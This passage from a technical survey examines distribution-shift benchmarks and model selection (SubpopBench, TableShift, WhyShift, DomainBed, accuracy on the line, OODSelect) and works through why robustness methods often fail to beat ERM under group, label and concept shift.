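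| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Over all 12 datasets, the loss is 2.4 points for worst-class accuracy and 10.2 for average accuracy, so worst-class accuracy still has an advantage, but a smaller one than on the six selected datasets.

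The method works because a class's accuracy is the weighted average of its groups' accuracies. If the groups within a class do about equally well, as in CheXpert and MIMICNotes, the worst class is a good substitute for the worst group. In CelebA, blond men make up less than 6% of the blond class, so their accuracy can fall sharply while the class's accuracy barely changes. The hospital detector in CXRMultisite is the extreme case. Its worst-class accuracy is about 90%, so it would score well on this criterion, although it misclassifies nearly every patient in two of the four groups.

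Selecting models without group labels in the validation set lowers scores by less than two points on average over all datasets, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the labels may not be necessary. But this average includes many datasets on which the labels make no difference. The 17 methods lose an average of 5.7 points on CelebA and 4.8 on CivilComments, and some lose much more. Class reweighting on CivilComments scores 69.9% when group labels guide the selection and 59.3% when they don't, which is below ERM's 63.2%. This probably explains why class balancing did well on CivilComments in earlier studies and badly in the main comparison here.

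Delzer and Bender found that even with group labels, selection requires enough examples from each group. The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which existing benchmarks, including SubpopBench, hadn't covered. It makes small changes to an image until the model's prediction flips, then adds such images to the training data. It was the only method they compared that didn't need group labels, which is a considerable advantage if the smallest group has 34 validation images.

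Another way to reduce the need for labels is to describe the attribute in words. Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024), in *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, use CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space of features. For CelebA, they train a small extra layer so that an image's features match descriptions of a man and of a woman equally well, while staying as close as possible to the original features. The training photos don't need gender labels, but they still use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training.

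This requires knowing the attribute and describing it in words that the network associates with the right visual features. That is easy for gender in portraits but much harder for the difference between a Boston X-ray and a Stanford one, and harder still if a model relies on several attributes. SubpopBench uses only one attribute per dataset, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another.

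## Hospital and survey records in tables (TableShift)

Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep much of their data in tables, with one row per person and columns such as age, diagnosis or income. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 prediction tasks on such data, each with a yes-or-no label and a held-out domain. The gaps in the table are for whichever of XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard methods for tabular data, did better on the validation data.

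| Task | Label | Held-out domain | "Yes" labels, ID | "Yes" labels, OOD | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Pupil's next answer is correct | Ten schools | 69.5% | 43.7% | 34.5 |
| College Scorecard | Low graduation rate | Certain types of college | 12.7% | 31.1% | 11.2 |
| ICU mortality | Death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 8.5% | 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Readmission | Diabetic patient returns to hospital | Emergency room admissions | 41.6% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
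| Diabetes | Diagnosis | Everyone except non-Hispanic White people | 12.7% | 17.4% | 4.5 |
| ICU stay | More than three days | Medicare patients | 39.8% | 45.6% | 3.4 |
| Voting | Voted for president | Southern states | 80.4% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | Received them in the past year | East South Central states | 19.1% | 22.0% | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Unemployed | People without a high school education | 3.4% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
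| Income | At least $56,000 | New England | 32.1% | 39.8% | 1.3 |
| Home equity credit | Payment at least 90 days late | Applicants with a poor external risk score | 25.5% | 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Covered | Disabled people | 22.4% | 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Sepsis | Onset within six hours | Patients in intensive care for over 47 hours | 1.2% | 7.5% | 6.1 |
| Childhood lead | High level in the blood | Poor households | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.1 |
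| Hypertension | Diagnosis | Overweight and obese people | 40.2% | 58.4% | 4.4 |

In the last five tasks, the training data form a single domain, so methods that compare domains, such as IRM and CORAL, can't run.

TableShift, like WILDS, includes only tasks that show a shift gap. Where several splits were plausible, Gardner and colleagues kept the one with the largest gap for the tree methods. For the sepsis task, they first tried training at one hospital and testing at another, but found no gap, so they split the patients by length of stay instead.

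### Readmission of diabetic patients

The readmission task is to predict whether a patient with diabetes will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The records come from 130 US hospitals and other facilities and cover 1999 to 2008. Each row describes one hospital stay of 1 to 14 days. The more than 50 columns include the patient's age, race and gender, the diagnosis, the medications, the number of lab tests, the result of a long-term blood sugar test and the number of hospital visits in the previous year. About 42% to 49% of patients are labeled as readmitted, which is implausibly high for 30 days, so the label may include later readmissions.

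Patients arrive from 21 sources, such as a doctor's referral or a transfer from another hospital. TableShift trains on 20 and holds out the emergency room. There are 34,288 training rows, 4,287 ID test rows and 50,968 OOD test rows, so the held-out domain contains more than half of all patients. For each method, Gardner's team tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best ID validation accuracy.

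| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NODE (a neural network modelled on trees) | 65.9 | 62.4 | 3.5 |
| CatBoost | 65.9 | 61.8 | 4.1 |
| LightGBM | 65.8 | 59.8 | 6.0 |
| Plain neural network | 64.8 | 61.2 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO | 63.9 | 60.0 | 3.9 |
| CORAL | 62.2 | 57.1 | 5.1 |
| IRM | 59.5 | 55.0 | 4.5 |
| DANN | 58.4 | 50.6 | 7.8 |
| Always answering "no" | 58.4 | 50.6 | 7.8 |

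DANN's scores are exactly those of a model that predicts no readmission for anyone. CatBoost beats this baseline (the last row) by 7.5 points on familiar admission sources and by 11.2 points in the emergency room. By that standard, CatBoost is more useful under the shift, although its accuracy is lower.

### How label frequencies produce a gap

Gardner and colleagues found that tasks with a larger change in label frequency tend to have larger shift gaps, with a correlation of 0.71. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Let $s$ be a model's accuracy on people whose true label is "yes", $t$ its accuracy on the others, and $p$ the share of "yes" labels. Its overall accuracy is $ps + (1-p)t$. If $s$ and $t$ stay the same in the new domain, then

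$$\text{shift gap} = (p_{\text{OOD}} - p_{\text{ID}})(t - s)$$

Most models are more accurate on the common label than on the rare one. So if "yes" is rare in the training data and more common in the test data, overall accuracy falls even when accuracy on each label stays the same.

The public health insurance task has the largest change in label frequency. A model that correctly classified 44% of people with public insurance and 91.5% of the others in both domains would score 80.9% ID and 61.3% OOD. The plain neural network scored 80.8% and 61.2%. The change in label frequency is therefore large enough to produce the whole gap, but TableShift reports only overall accuracy, so these scores don't prove that the network's accuracy within each group stayed constant.

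On some tasks, the models hardly use the columns. All 12 methods tested on childhood lead scored 97.1% ID and 92.0% OOD, the same as always answering "no". On sepsis, 11 of 12 methods also matched the accuracy of always answering "no", as did eight of 12 on home equity credit. The gap between their ID and OOD accuracy therefore equals the change in label frequency. Unlike accuracy, AUC would show whether these models can rank people by risk.

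Gardner's team also claims that ID accuracy and the squared change in label frequency together explain 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. In a fit to the 15 XGBoost results, the same two variables explain only about 77%. The published figure probably measures variation from zero instead of from the average. That calculation gives 99% for the XGBoost results too, and would give a high figure for almost any fit.

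Methods meant for label shift didn't solve the problem. One of them, Group DRO with the two labels as its groups, scored 77.6% ID and 36.4% OOD on public health insurance, again exactly what predicting "no" for everyone would score. Group DRO should prevent this by giving more weight to the insured as their loss rises, so training or the choice of settings probably went wrong.

### Smaller gaps without better results

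Across all tasks and models, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, with a correlation of 0.81. Much of this correlation comes from differences between tasks, since unemployment is easier to predict than readmission in any domain. Gardner and colleagues report that robustness methods narrow the shift gap by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy.

A robustness method can shrink the accuracy gap between domains without improving accuracy in the new one. Suppose a model correctly classifies 850 of 1,000 patients in its training domain and 780 of 1,000 in a new domain, a gap of 7 points. It gets 50 of the 850 right only because of a billing code that has no predictive value in the new domain. After a robustness method removes the code, the model correctly classifies 800 patients in the training domain and still 780 in the new one, so the gap shrinks to 2 points.

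On the income task, DANN scored 81.5% in-distribution and 81.2% out-of-distribution, compared with 82.8% and 81.3% for the plain neural network. The gap narrowed from 1.5 points to 0.3 only because in-distribution accuracy fell.

The averages are weaker evidence because they don't cover the same tasks for every method. Methods that compare domains were impractical to run on ASSISTments, which has about 700 training schools. ASSISTments has the largest gap of any task, so the averages for standard models include that gap and the averages for these methods don't. The last three columns below use only the nine tasks that all of these methods ran on.

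| Method | Published average gap | ID, same nine tasks | OOD, same nine tasks | Gap, same nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 7.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 4.5 |
| NODE | 7.2 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 4.0 |
| Plain neural network | 7.1 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 4.1 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 4.7 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| IRM | 5.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |

When compared on equal terms, Group DRO, CORAL and IRM don't narrow the gap between the two domains. They lose accuracy in both, and IRM loses the most.

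### Trees and neural networks

CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of simple questions, such as whether they had more than two hospital visits last year. The three methods build many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

CatBoost performs best overall in TableShift. Its OOD accuracy averages 99.4% of the best result on each task, compared with 96.8% for FT-Transformer, the best neural network, and 96.4% for both XGBoost and LightGBM. Much of its lead comes from home equity credit, where it scored 58.2% OOD, compared with 43.1% for XGBoost. Always answering "yes" on this task would score 56.9%, only slightly less than CatBoost. Without this task, CatBoost's lead over XGBoost shrinks from 3.0 points to about 1.4.

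Trees have the clearest advantage in predicting the length of ICU stays, where all three tree models scored between 65% and 68% OOD. The plain neural network scored 54.4%, the same as always giving the same answer. This task has only 8,634 training rows and so many columns that some of the larger networks were impractical to train.

Gardner and colleagues also combined Group DRO with three stronger neural networks on five tasks. The combinations performed little or no better than ERM, and they suggest that Group DRO may mainly help weak models. Group DRO is hard to combine with tree ensembles because it needs a model that can be trained by gradient descent.

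### Changed inputs or a changed relation

TableShift can't show how much of its performance gaps comes from concept shift. Its measure of concept shift compares the internal features that a neural network computes for people in each domain. This measure doesn't use labels from the new domain, so it is another measure of change in the inputs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the JTT team), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the benchmark WhyShift to separate the two. It uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records, mostly with shifts between places. Their method constructs a shared population $S$ of people who could plausibly come from either domain. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input $x$ in training and at test, its frequency in $S$ is proportional to

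$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Suppose an income model from California is used in Puerto Rico, and the only input is whether someone works in an office or on a farm. California has 80% office workers and Puerto Rico 20%, so $S$ has half of each. The model's accuracy is

| | Office workers | Farm workers | Average in the domain | Average in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 85% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
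| Puerto Rico | 75% | 70% | 71% | 72.5% |

The total drop is 12 points, from 83% to 71%. The change in the mix of workers accounts for 4.5 points (83% to 80%, and 72.5% to 71%). The other 7.5 points (80% to 72.5%) come from a change in the relation between job and income, because that step compares the same mix of workers in two places. The comparison works only where the domains overlap, a limitation that Chen and Xia set out to remove.

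The next table shows seven shifts from WhyShift. For each shift, Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and checked how well a straight line predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Training → test | Accuracy drop | Share from concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
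| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu's team created the last shift by changing the age mix within California, because natural shifts that came mainly from changes in the inputs were hard to find. Performance dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or periods. Concept shift caused most of the drop in 87% of these pairs by one count in the paper and 80% by another.

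The correlation Gardner's team found across tasks is therefore a poor guide within a single task. When the relation changes, the model with the best ID accuracy may not be the best to deploy, and the ranking of methods differs from one shift to the next. The performance of DRO methods varied widely with their settings, and methods for imbalanced data or fairness did about as well as XGBoost.

Liu and colleagues think concept shift is so common in tables because relevant columns are missing. A photo usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, while a census record contains little information about the local economy.

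### What reweighting can't repair

Reweighting can correct the frequencies of inputs as it does those of groups, by giving each training example a weight of $q(x)/p(x)$. But the labels still come from the training domain. Suppose 60% of Californians with a certain census record earn over $50,000, and only 30% of Puerto Ricans with the same record do. Counting each of these Californians ten times leaves the share at 60%, so the model will still predict a high income, which is wrong for 70% of the Puerto Ricans with that record. Weights can only make a model fit some inputs better at the expense of others, which helps if it is too simple to fit them all well and the favored inputs are the ones more common in the test domain.

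Weights based on labels, by contrast, do change that 60%. They are the right correction when nothing but the label frequencies has changed and the new frequencies are known. A change in the local economy would probably affect more than the label frequencies.

Adding a column can work much better. The XGBoost model in the California example scored 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added the census variable for how well someone speaks English, the scores were 81.8% and 79.7%, so the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The variable barely changed accuracy in California, so in-distribution results alone would have given no reason to include it. It probably helps because the model can base its predictions for Puerto Ricans on the Californians whose job prospects are most similar.

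*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of such cases based on a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the inputs and the label and whose distribution differs between domains. For example, a weak local job market might keep people in school longer and also lower wages. More schooling could then go with higher income within every region but lower income in the pooled data. In a simulation with this structure, IRM and Group DRO learned the same wrong trend as ERM. Adding each domain's average inputs to the model corrected the direction of the trend, and adding a column related to the hidden factor improved predictions further.

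Reddy and colleagues use this to explain a result from Nastl and Hardt's earlier study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models given all available columns did better, both ID and OOD, than models given only the likely causes of the label. The result counts against the idea behind IRM, which would discard any column whose relation to the label varies between domains, because such a column may hold the only information about how the domains differ.

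### Insurance claims from year to year

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) examined how often a medical model becomes outdated after a year. They chose outcomes by how common they are rather than by how badly a model does, which avoids the selection problem in TableShift and WILDS. Their data cover more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The 242 outcomes comprise 100 diagnoses, 100 abnormal lab results and 42 kinds of procedure. A model uses over 15,000 features of a patient's past 30 days to predict whether the outcome will occur in the next three months.

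For each outcome and year, the scan works as follows:

1. Train one model on last year's data and another on this year's.
2. Test both on held-out data from this year, and record a shift if the newer model is significantly better.
3. Label each patient by whether the older model had the higher loss, train a classifier to predict these labels, and repeat the test on the group it picks out.
4. Correct for the large number of tests, so that about 5% of the reported shifts at most should be false alarms, and drop differences too small to matter in practice.

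Step 2 measures the performance lost by training on the wrong distribution, which WILDS could only approximate. A year with sicker or less predictable patients affects both models, so it doesn't count as a shift.

Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year between 2015 and 2020, 9.7% showed a shift in the whole population. So for most outcomes, a year-old model is about as good as a new one. This result is closer to the small effect of time on product reviews than to the large drops in Wild-Time's hospital tasks, though those tasks cover longer periods.

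The search for affected groups found one in 93.0% of the combinations, but that number is harder to interpret. Any two models trained on different samples will disagree on some patients, and the search looks for those on whom the older one is worse. Training two models on random halves of the same year's data would show how many such groups appear without any passage of time. The groups can also depend on the outcome itself, in which case a doctor can't know in advance who belongs to them. For example, if cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, an older model will miss cancers among people aged 45 to 50, and the affected group is the people of that age who turn out to have cancer.

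### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, they predict the missing labels without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* points out that in pretraining, the labelled rows and the new rows always come from the same process. The networks therefore learn to predict as if there were no shift.

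One response is to pretrain on synthetic tables whose underlying causal relations change over time, as *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) does. *When to Trust a PFN* tested this model on 14 datasets and found that the change in pretraining did not close the shift gap and made results measurably worse on Waterbirds and two other image datasets. Those three are not a fair test of a model built for gradual change, since the unusual backgrounds in Waterbirds have nothing to do with time, but users often don't know which kind of shift to expect.

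*When to Trust a PFN* proposes an alarm for distribution shift instead. The alarm briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled familiar rows. Accuracy on the familiar rows suffers when the batch resembles them, so if the network can do both, the batch is probably different. The alarm needs no labels for the new rows, and it reacted less than other detectors to shifts that don't harm accuracy. Its theoretical guarantee of detection covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires didn't hold on any of the ten datasets checked.

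## How model selection and pretraining change the results

Researchers who test domain generalization methods must choose each method's settings without using the test domain. A hospital can face a similar problem when it has several candidate models for a new site but no labels from that site to compare them with. Researchers choose the settings in different ways, which is one reason the same method can rank high in one paper and low in another. They also start from different pretrained networks.

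### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods under identical conditions. Its seven image datasets include Colored MNIST, PACS (objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and Terra Incognita (wildlife photos from four camera locations). They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine methods. They ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks, and compared three rules for choosing among the 20 candidates:

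- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** omits one training domain at a time, measures accuracy on the omitted domain and averages the results. The best settings are then used to train on all the training domains. This assumes that old and new domains come from one larger population of domains.
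- **Oracle selection** uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it indicates how much a better rule might gain.

The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains for five of the methods. The second column for each rule leaves out Colored MNIST. MMD is similar to CORAL but compares feature distributions with a different measure.

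| Method | Training-domain | Without Colored MNIST | Leave-one-out | Without Colored MNIST | Oracle | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.8 | 63.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 71.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 69.6 |

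No method beats ERM by more than a point under any model selection rule, but the ranking of methods depends on the rule. MMD is slightly behind ERM with training-domain validation and slightly ahead with the other two rules. IRM goes from a point behind ERM to slightly ahead with oracle selection.

Nearly all of this reshuffling comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, CORAL, ERM and MMD rank in the same order under every selection rule, and IRM is always behind all three. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection, but both scored about 52% with training-domain validation. So IRM can find the stable feature in this dataset, but only if its settings are chosen using labels from the test environment. Two papers that both measure correctly will therefore reach different conclusions about IRM if only one of them tunes on the test environment.

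Colored MNIST also accounts for about four fifths of the gap between ERM's averages under the first two rules. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test environment, and 90% and 10% of the time in the two training environments. Colour is useless in the pooled training data, so ERM learns the digit's shape and is right about 75% of the time. But leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only one of these environments at a time. A network trained at 90% agreement predicts from colour and is right only 10% of the time in the other environment, and vice versa. Settings under which the network barely learns anything score 50%, so the rule selects them. This probably explains most of ERM's fall from 52.0% to 34.2%.

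On the other six datasets, leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's score by only 0.8 points on average. Part of that drop may be because it tunes hyperparameters on models trained on one fewer domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Researchers still commonly use different rules, even within their own work. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes several new domain generalization methods. It uses an OOD validation set for two WILDS datasets, leave-one-domain-out validation for PACS and Colored MNIST, and training-domain validation for DomainBed. Each choice follows an established practice, but the results don't show how a single method with a single rule would perform across all these benchmarks.

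*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more cautious in the original DomainBed paper. Their ERM beat the best published results on four datasets by one or two points, but it used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more thorough tuning than was usual, and they acknowledge that competing methods might improve with the same changes. Their reruns of eight competing methods are better evidence than this comparison with published results.

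### A separate validation hospital

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues set aside an OOD validation set from domains in neither the training nor the test set, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. They found that choosing models on such a set worked at least as well as ID validation, which seems to contradict DomainBed.

However, the two studies tested different things. DomainBed has no separate validation domain, so its cross-validation holds out training domains during tuning, while WILDS keeps the training set whole. WILDS also uses the validation set to decide when to stop training, whereas DomainBed's oracle method trains every model for the same number of steps. On Camelyon17, ID validation favors models that memorize slides, because the validation patches overlap with the training patches.

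A separate validation domain takes labelled data away from training. The slides from the fourth hospital could have gone into the training set, where a fourth stain might have helped more than a better choice of settings. WILDS fixes the split, so its leaderboard comparisons don't measure this tradeoff. Results from a single validation hospital can also be a poor guide to results at the test hospital. CORAL and IRM did best at the validation hospital and worst at the test hospital.

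A hospital with data only from its own site can't use either design directly. If its slides come from several scanners, laboratories or years, it can treat these as domains and leave out one at a time. This helps guard against models that fail when the scanner changes, but it can't test for differences that never occur within the hospital. If the slides can't be divided this way, the default is ID validation, comparing models by their accuracy on their worst class if some classes are rare.

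Some methods estimate accuracy at the new site from unlabelled data, for example from the model's confidence or how stable its predictions are when the images are altered. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds them unreliable for subpopulation shift. On each of three datasets with this shift, at most one method's estimates had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true performance, and many methods' estimates were negatively correlated with it. Overconfidence may be the reason. On CelebA, ERM is most confident when it misclassifies blond men as not blond.

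Group labels don't always make selection reliable either. On Follicles, one of the image datasets that Delzer and Bender used, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test set, and some did worse than the model they were meant to correct. The model with the best validation score still did best on the test set. But when automatic group labels replaced the true ones, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

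Labelling a few slides from the new hospital is probably the most useful step. In the Camelyon17 experiment, adding a single labelled slide to the training set raised accuracy by about 12 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say of PACS that someone who wants to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label some.

### Accuracy on the line

Choosing by ID accuracy makes sense if models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they often do. Across many models, ID and OOD accuracy were strongly correlated on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photos), on a synthetic task about the position of objects, and on FMoW and iWildCam from WILDS. The correlation held across network designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

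The line appears after a transformation of the accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) \approx a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to a position on the normal curve (84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2), and $a$ is a constant for the shift. If $a = 2$, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy has about 69% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% ID accuracy has about 84%. Every model loses accuracy under the shift, but the ranking stays the same.

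On a dataset where models' OOD accuracy follows a line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracy, a debiasing method can raise OOD accuracy in two ways. It can move the model up the line, as any change that improves in-distribution accuracy does, or it can lift the model above the line, which Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. A table that lists only OOD accuracies doesn't show which of the two happened.

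The linear trend does not always hold. Miller and colleagues report weaker correlations on Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. They also show theoretically that, for normally distributed data, a change in covariance can affect the strength of the correlation. The WhyShift results showed that the trend is also unreliable for tabular data.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

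On a benchmark where better ID accuracy always brings better OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line, a model gains by using every correlation in the training data, including the ones that debiasing methods try to remove. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that such a benchmark can't test robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

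An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition in words. The correlation between the non-causal feature and the label must reverse under the shift, or the feature's signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

Colored MNIST illustrates what "sufficiently" means. Across its two training environments, colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. Compare a model that follows colour with one that follows shape, in test environments with different colour agreement:

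| Colour agrees with label at test | Colour model | Shape model | Better model at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | Shape |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | Shape |

In the first row, the correlation has weakened and the colour model has lost accuracy, so the dataset would show a shift gap. But a method that removes colour would still score lower than the colour model. In this simple case, removing colour improves accuracy only if colour agreement falls below 75%, the accuracy of the stable feature. WILDS and TableShift selected datasets that have a shift gap, but a gap doesn't guarantee that agreement has fallen that far.

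Salaudeen's team audited popular OOD datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, including many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a general-audience account of the research. The team also found evidence of spurious correlations in the Civil Comments data. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which abruptly change a correlation without anyone designing the change.

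Camelyon17's weak correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy isn't enough to make it a good candidate. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative, and that larger datasets don't fix this. On Camelyon17, test accuracy varies so much between identical training runs that this variation alone would weaken any correlation. A benchmark designer therefore has to show that a particular feature changed its relation to the label, and for tissue slides nobody has a list of the features to check.

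### Are harmless shifts the common ones?

If most natural datasets show accuracy on the line, most natural shifts may leave useful correlations intact, and removing those correlations would only reduce accuracy. This is a reasonable guide for choosing a model, and the results for ERM on DomainBed and WILDS are consistent with it. But these datasets aren't a random sample of real shifts, so they can't establish how often shifts preserve or break useful correlations.

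Average accuracy can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the misspecification argument, gives Stanford HAI the example of a network for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with this condition showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network used the tube as a cue. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs at both the old and the new hospital have a tube. A network that only detects tubes then finds 80% of the cases at each hospital. If a network that recognizes the collapsed lung itself finds 75%, with equally few false alarms, the tube detector scores higher on both ID and OOD data. But it misses every patient who has not yet been treated and so still needs the diagnosis.

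Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden failures in existing benchmarks. Their procedure, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of the OOD examples, of a given size, on which the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible.
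4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, meaning that models with better ID accuracy tend to do worse on it.

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from several hospital systems | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
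| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the full OOD set and −0.60 on the subset. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so the search isn't just collecting hard or mislabelled images. The result also held, though somewhat more weakly, when the search used one family of networks and the check used another.

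The two Camelyon17 hospitals each have more patches than either held-out hospital in WILDS, so these figures don't describe the official test set.

A negative correlation on a subset doesn't have to come from a spurious feature, though. As in BOSS, models may differ mainly in how readily they label a comment toxic. The search would then select toxic comments, on which models that use the label less readily do worse, and report a negative correlation. This could explain at most part of the CivilComments result, because a subset of nearly half the comments must contain many harmless ones. The evidence for a spurious feature is better for the X-rays. Those without any abnormality make up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the labels barely differ. But the subset has a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs (68% compared with 61%), and its mix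 of sex and race differs too.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that a correlation is harmless if it holds on average, but not to the claim that such shifts are common. A hospital that wants the fewest errors overall can often choose a model by ID accuracy. If it also has to avoid systematic errors on some patients, it needs to measure accuracy on those patients, because average accuracy won't reveal these errors, whether ID or OOD.

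### What pretraining adds

Many of the models in these comparisons are pretrained on other data, and using a better pretrained network can matter more than the choice of method, as it did with DINOv3 on FMoW. DomainBed's strong ERM results also came partly from fine-tuning a ResNet-50, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18.

The benefit of pretraining depends on how similar the pretraining data are to the task data. In SubpopBench, pretraining on more photos helped much more on Waterbirds than on chest X-rays.

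Pretraining gives a network more features, but the labelled data used for fine-tuning still determine which ones the classifier relies on. In CXRMultisite, for example, the hospital remains a useful cue even for a network with good features for the lungs. Grisi and colleagues ran experiments that linked hospital and label, and their results are consistent with this.

Pretraining can still help with a spurious correlation, as it did on Waterbirds. The backgrounds in the fine-tuning data were just as misleading, but using the background improves predictions less when a network recognizes birds well. Pretraining probably helps most when the stable feature is hard to learn from the labelled data alone, and least when the shortcut would predict the label better than the stable feature even if the network recognized that feature perfectly.

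### When the pretraining data overlap with the test

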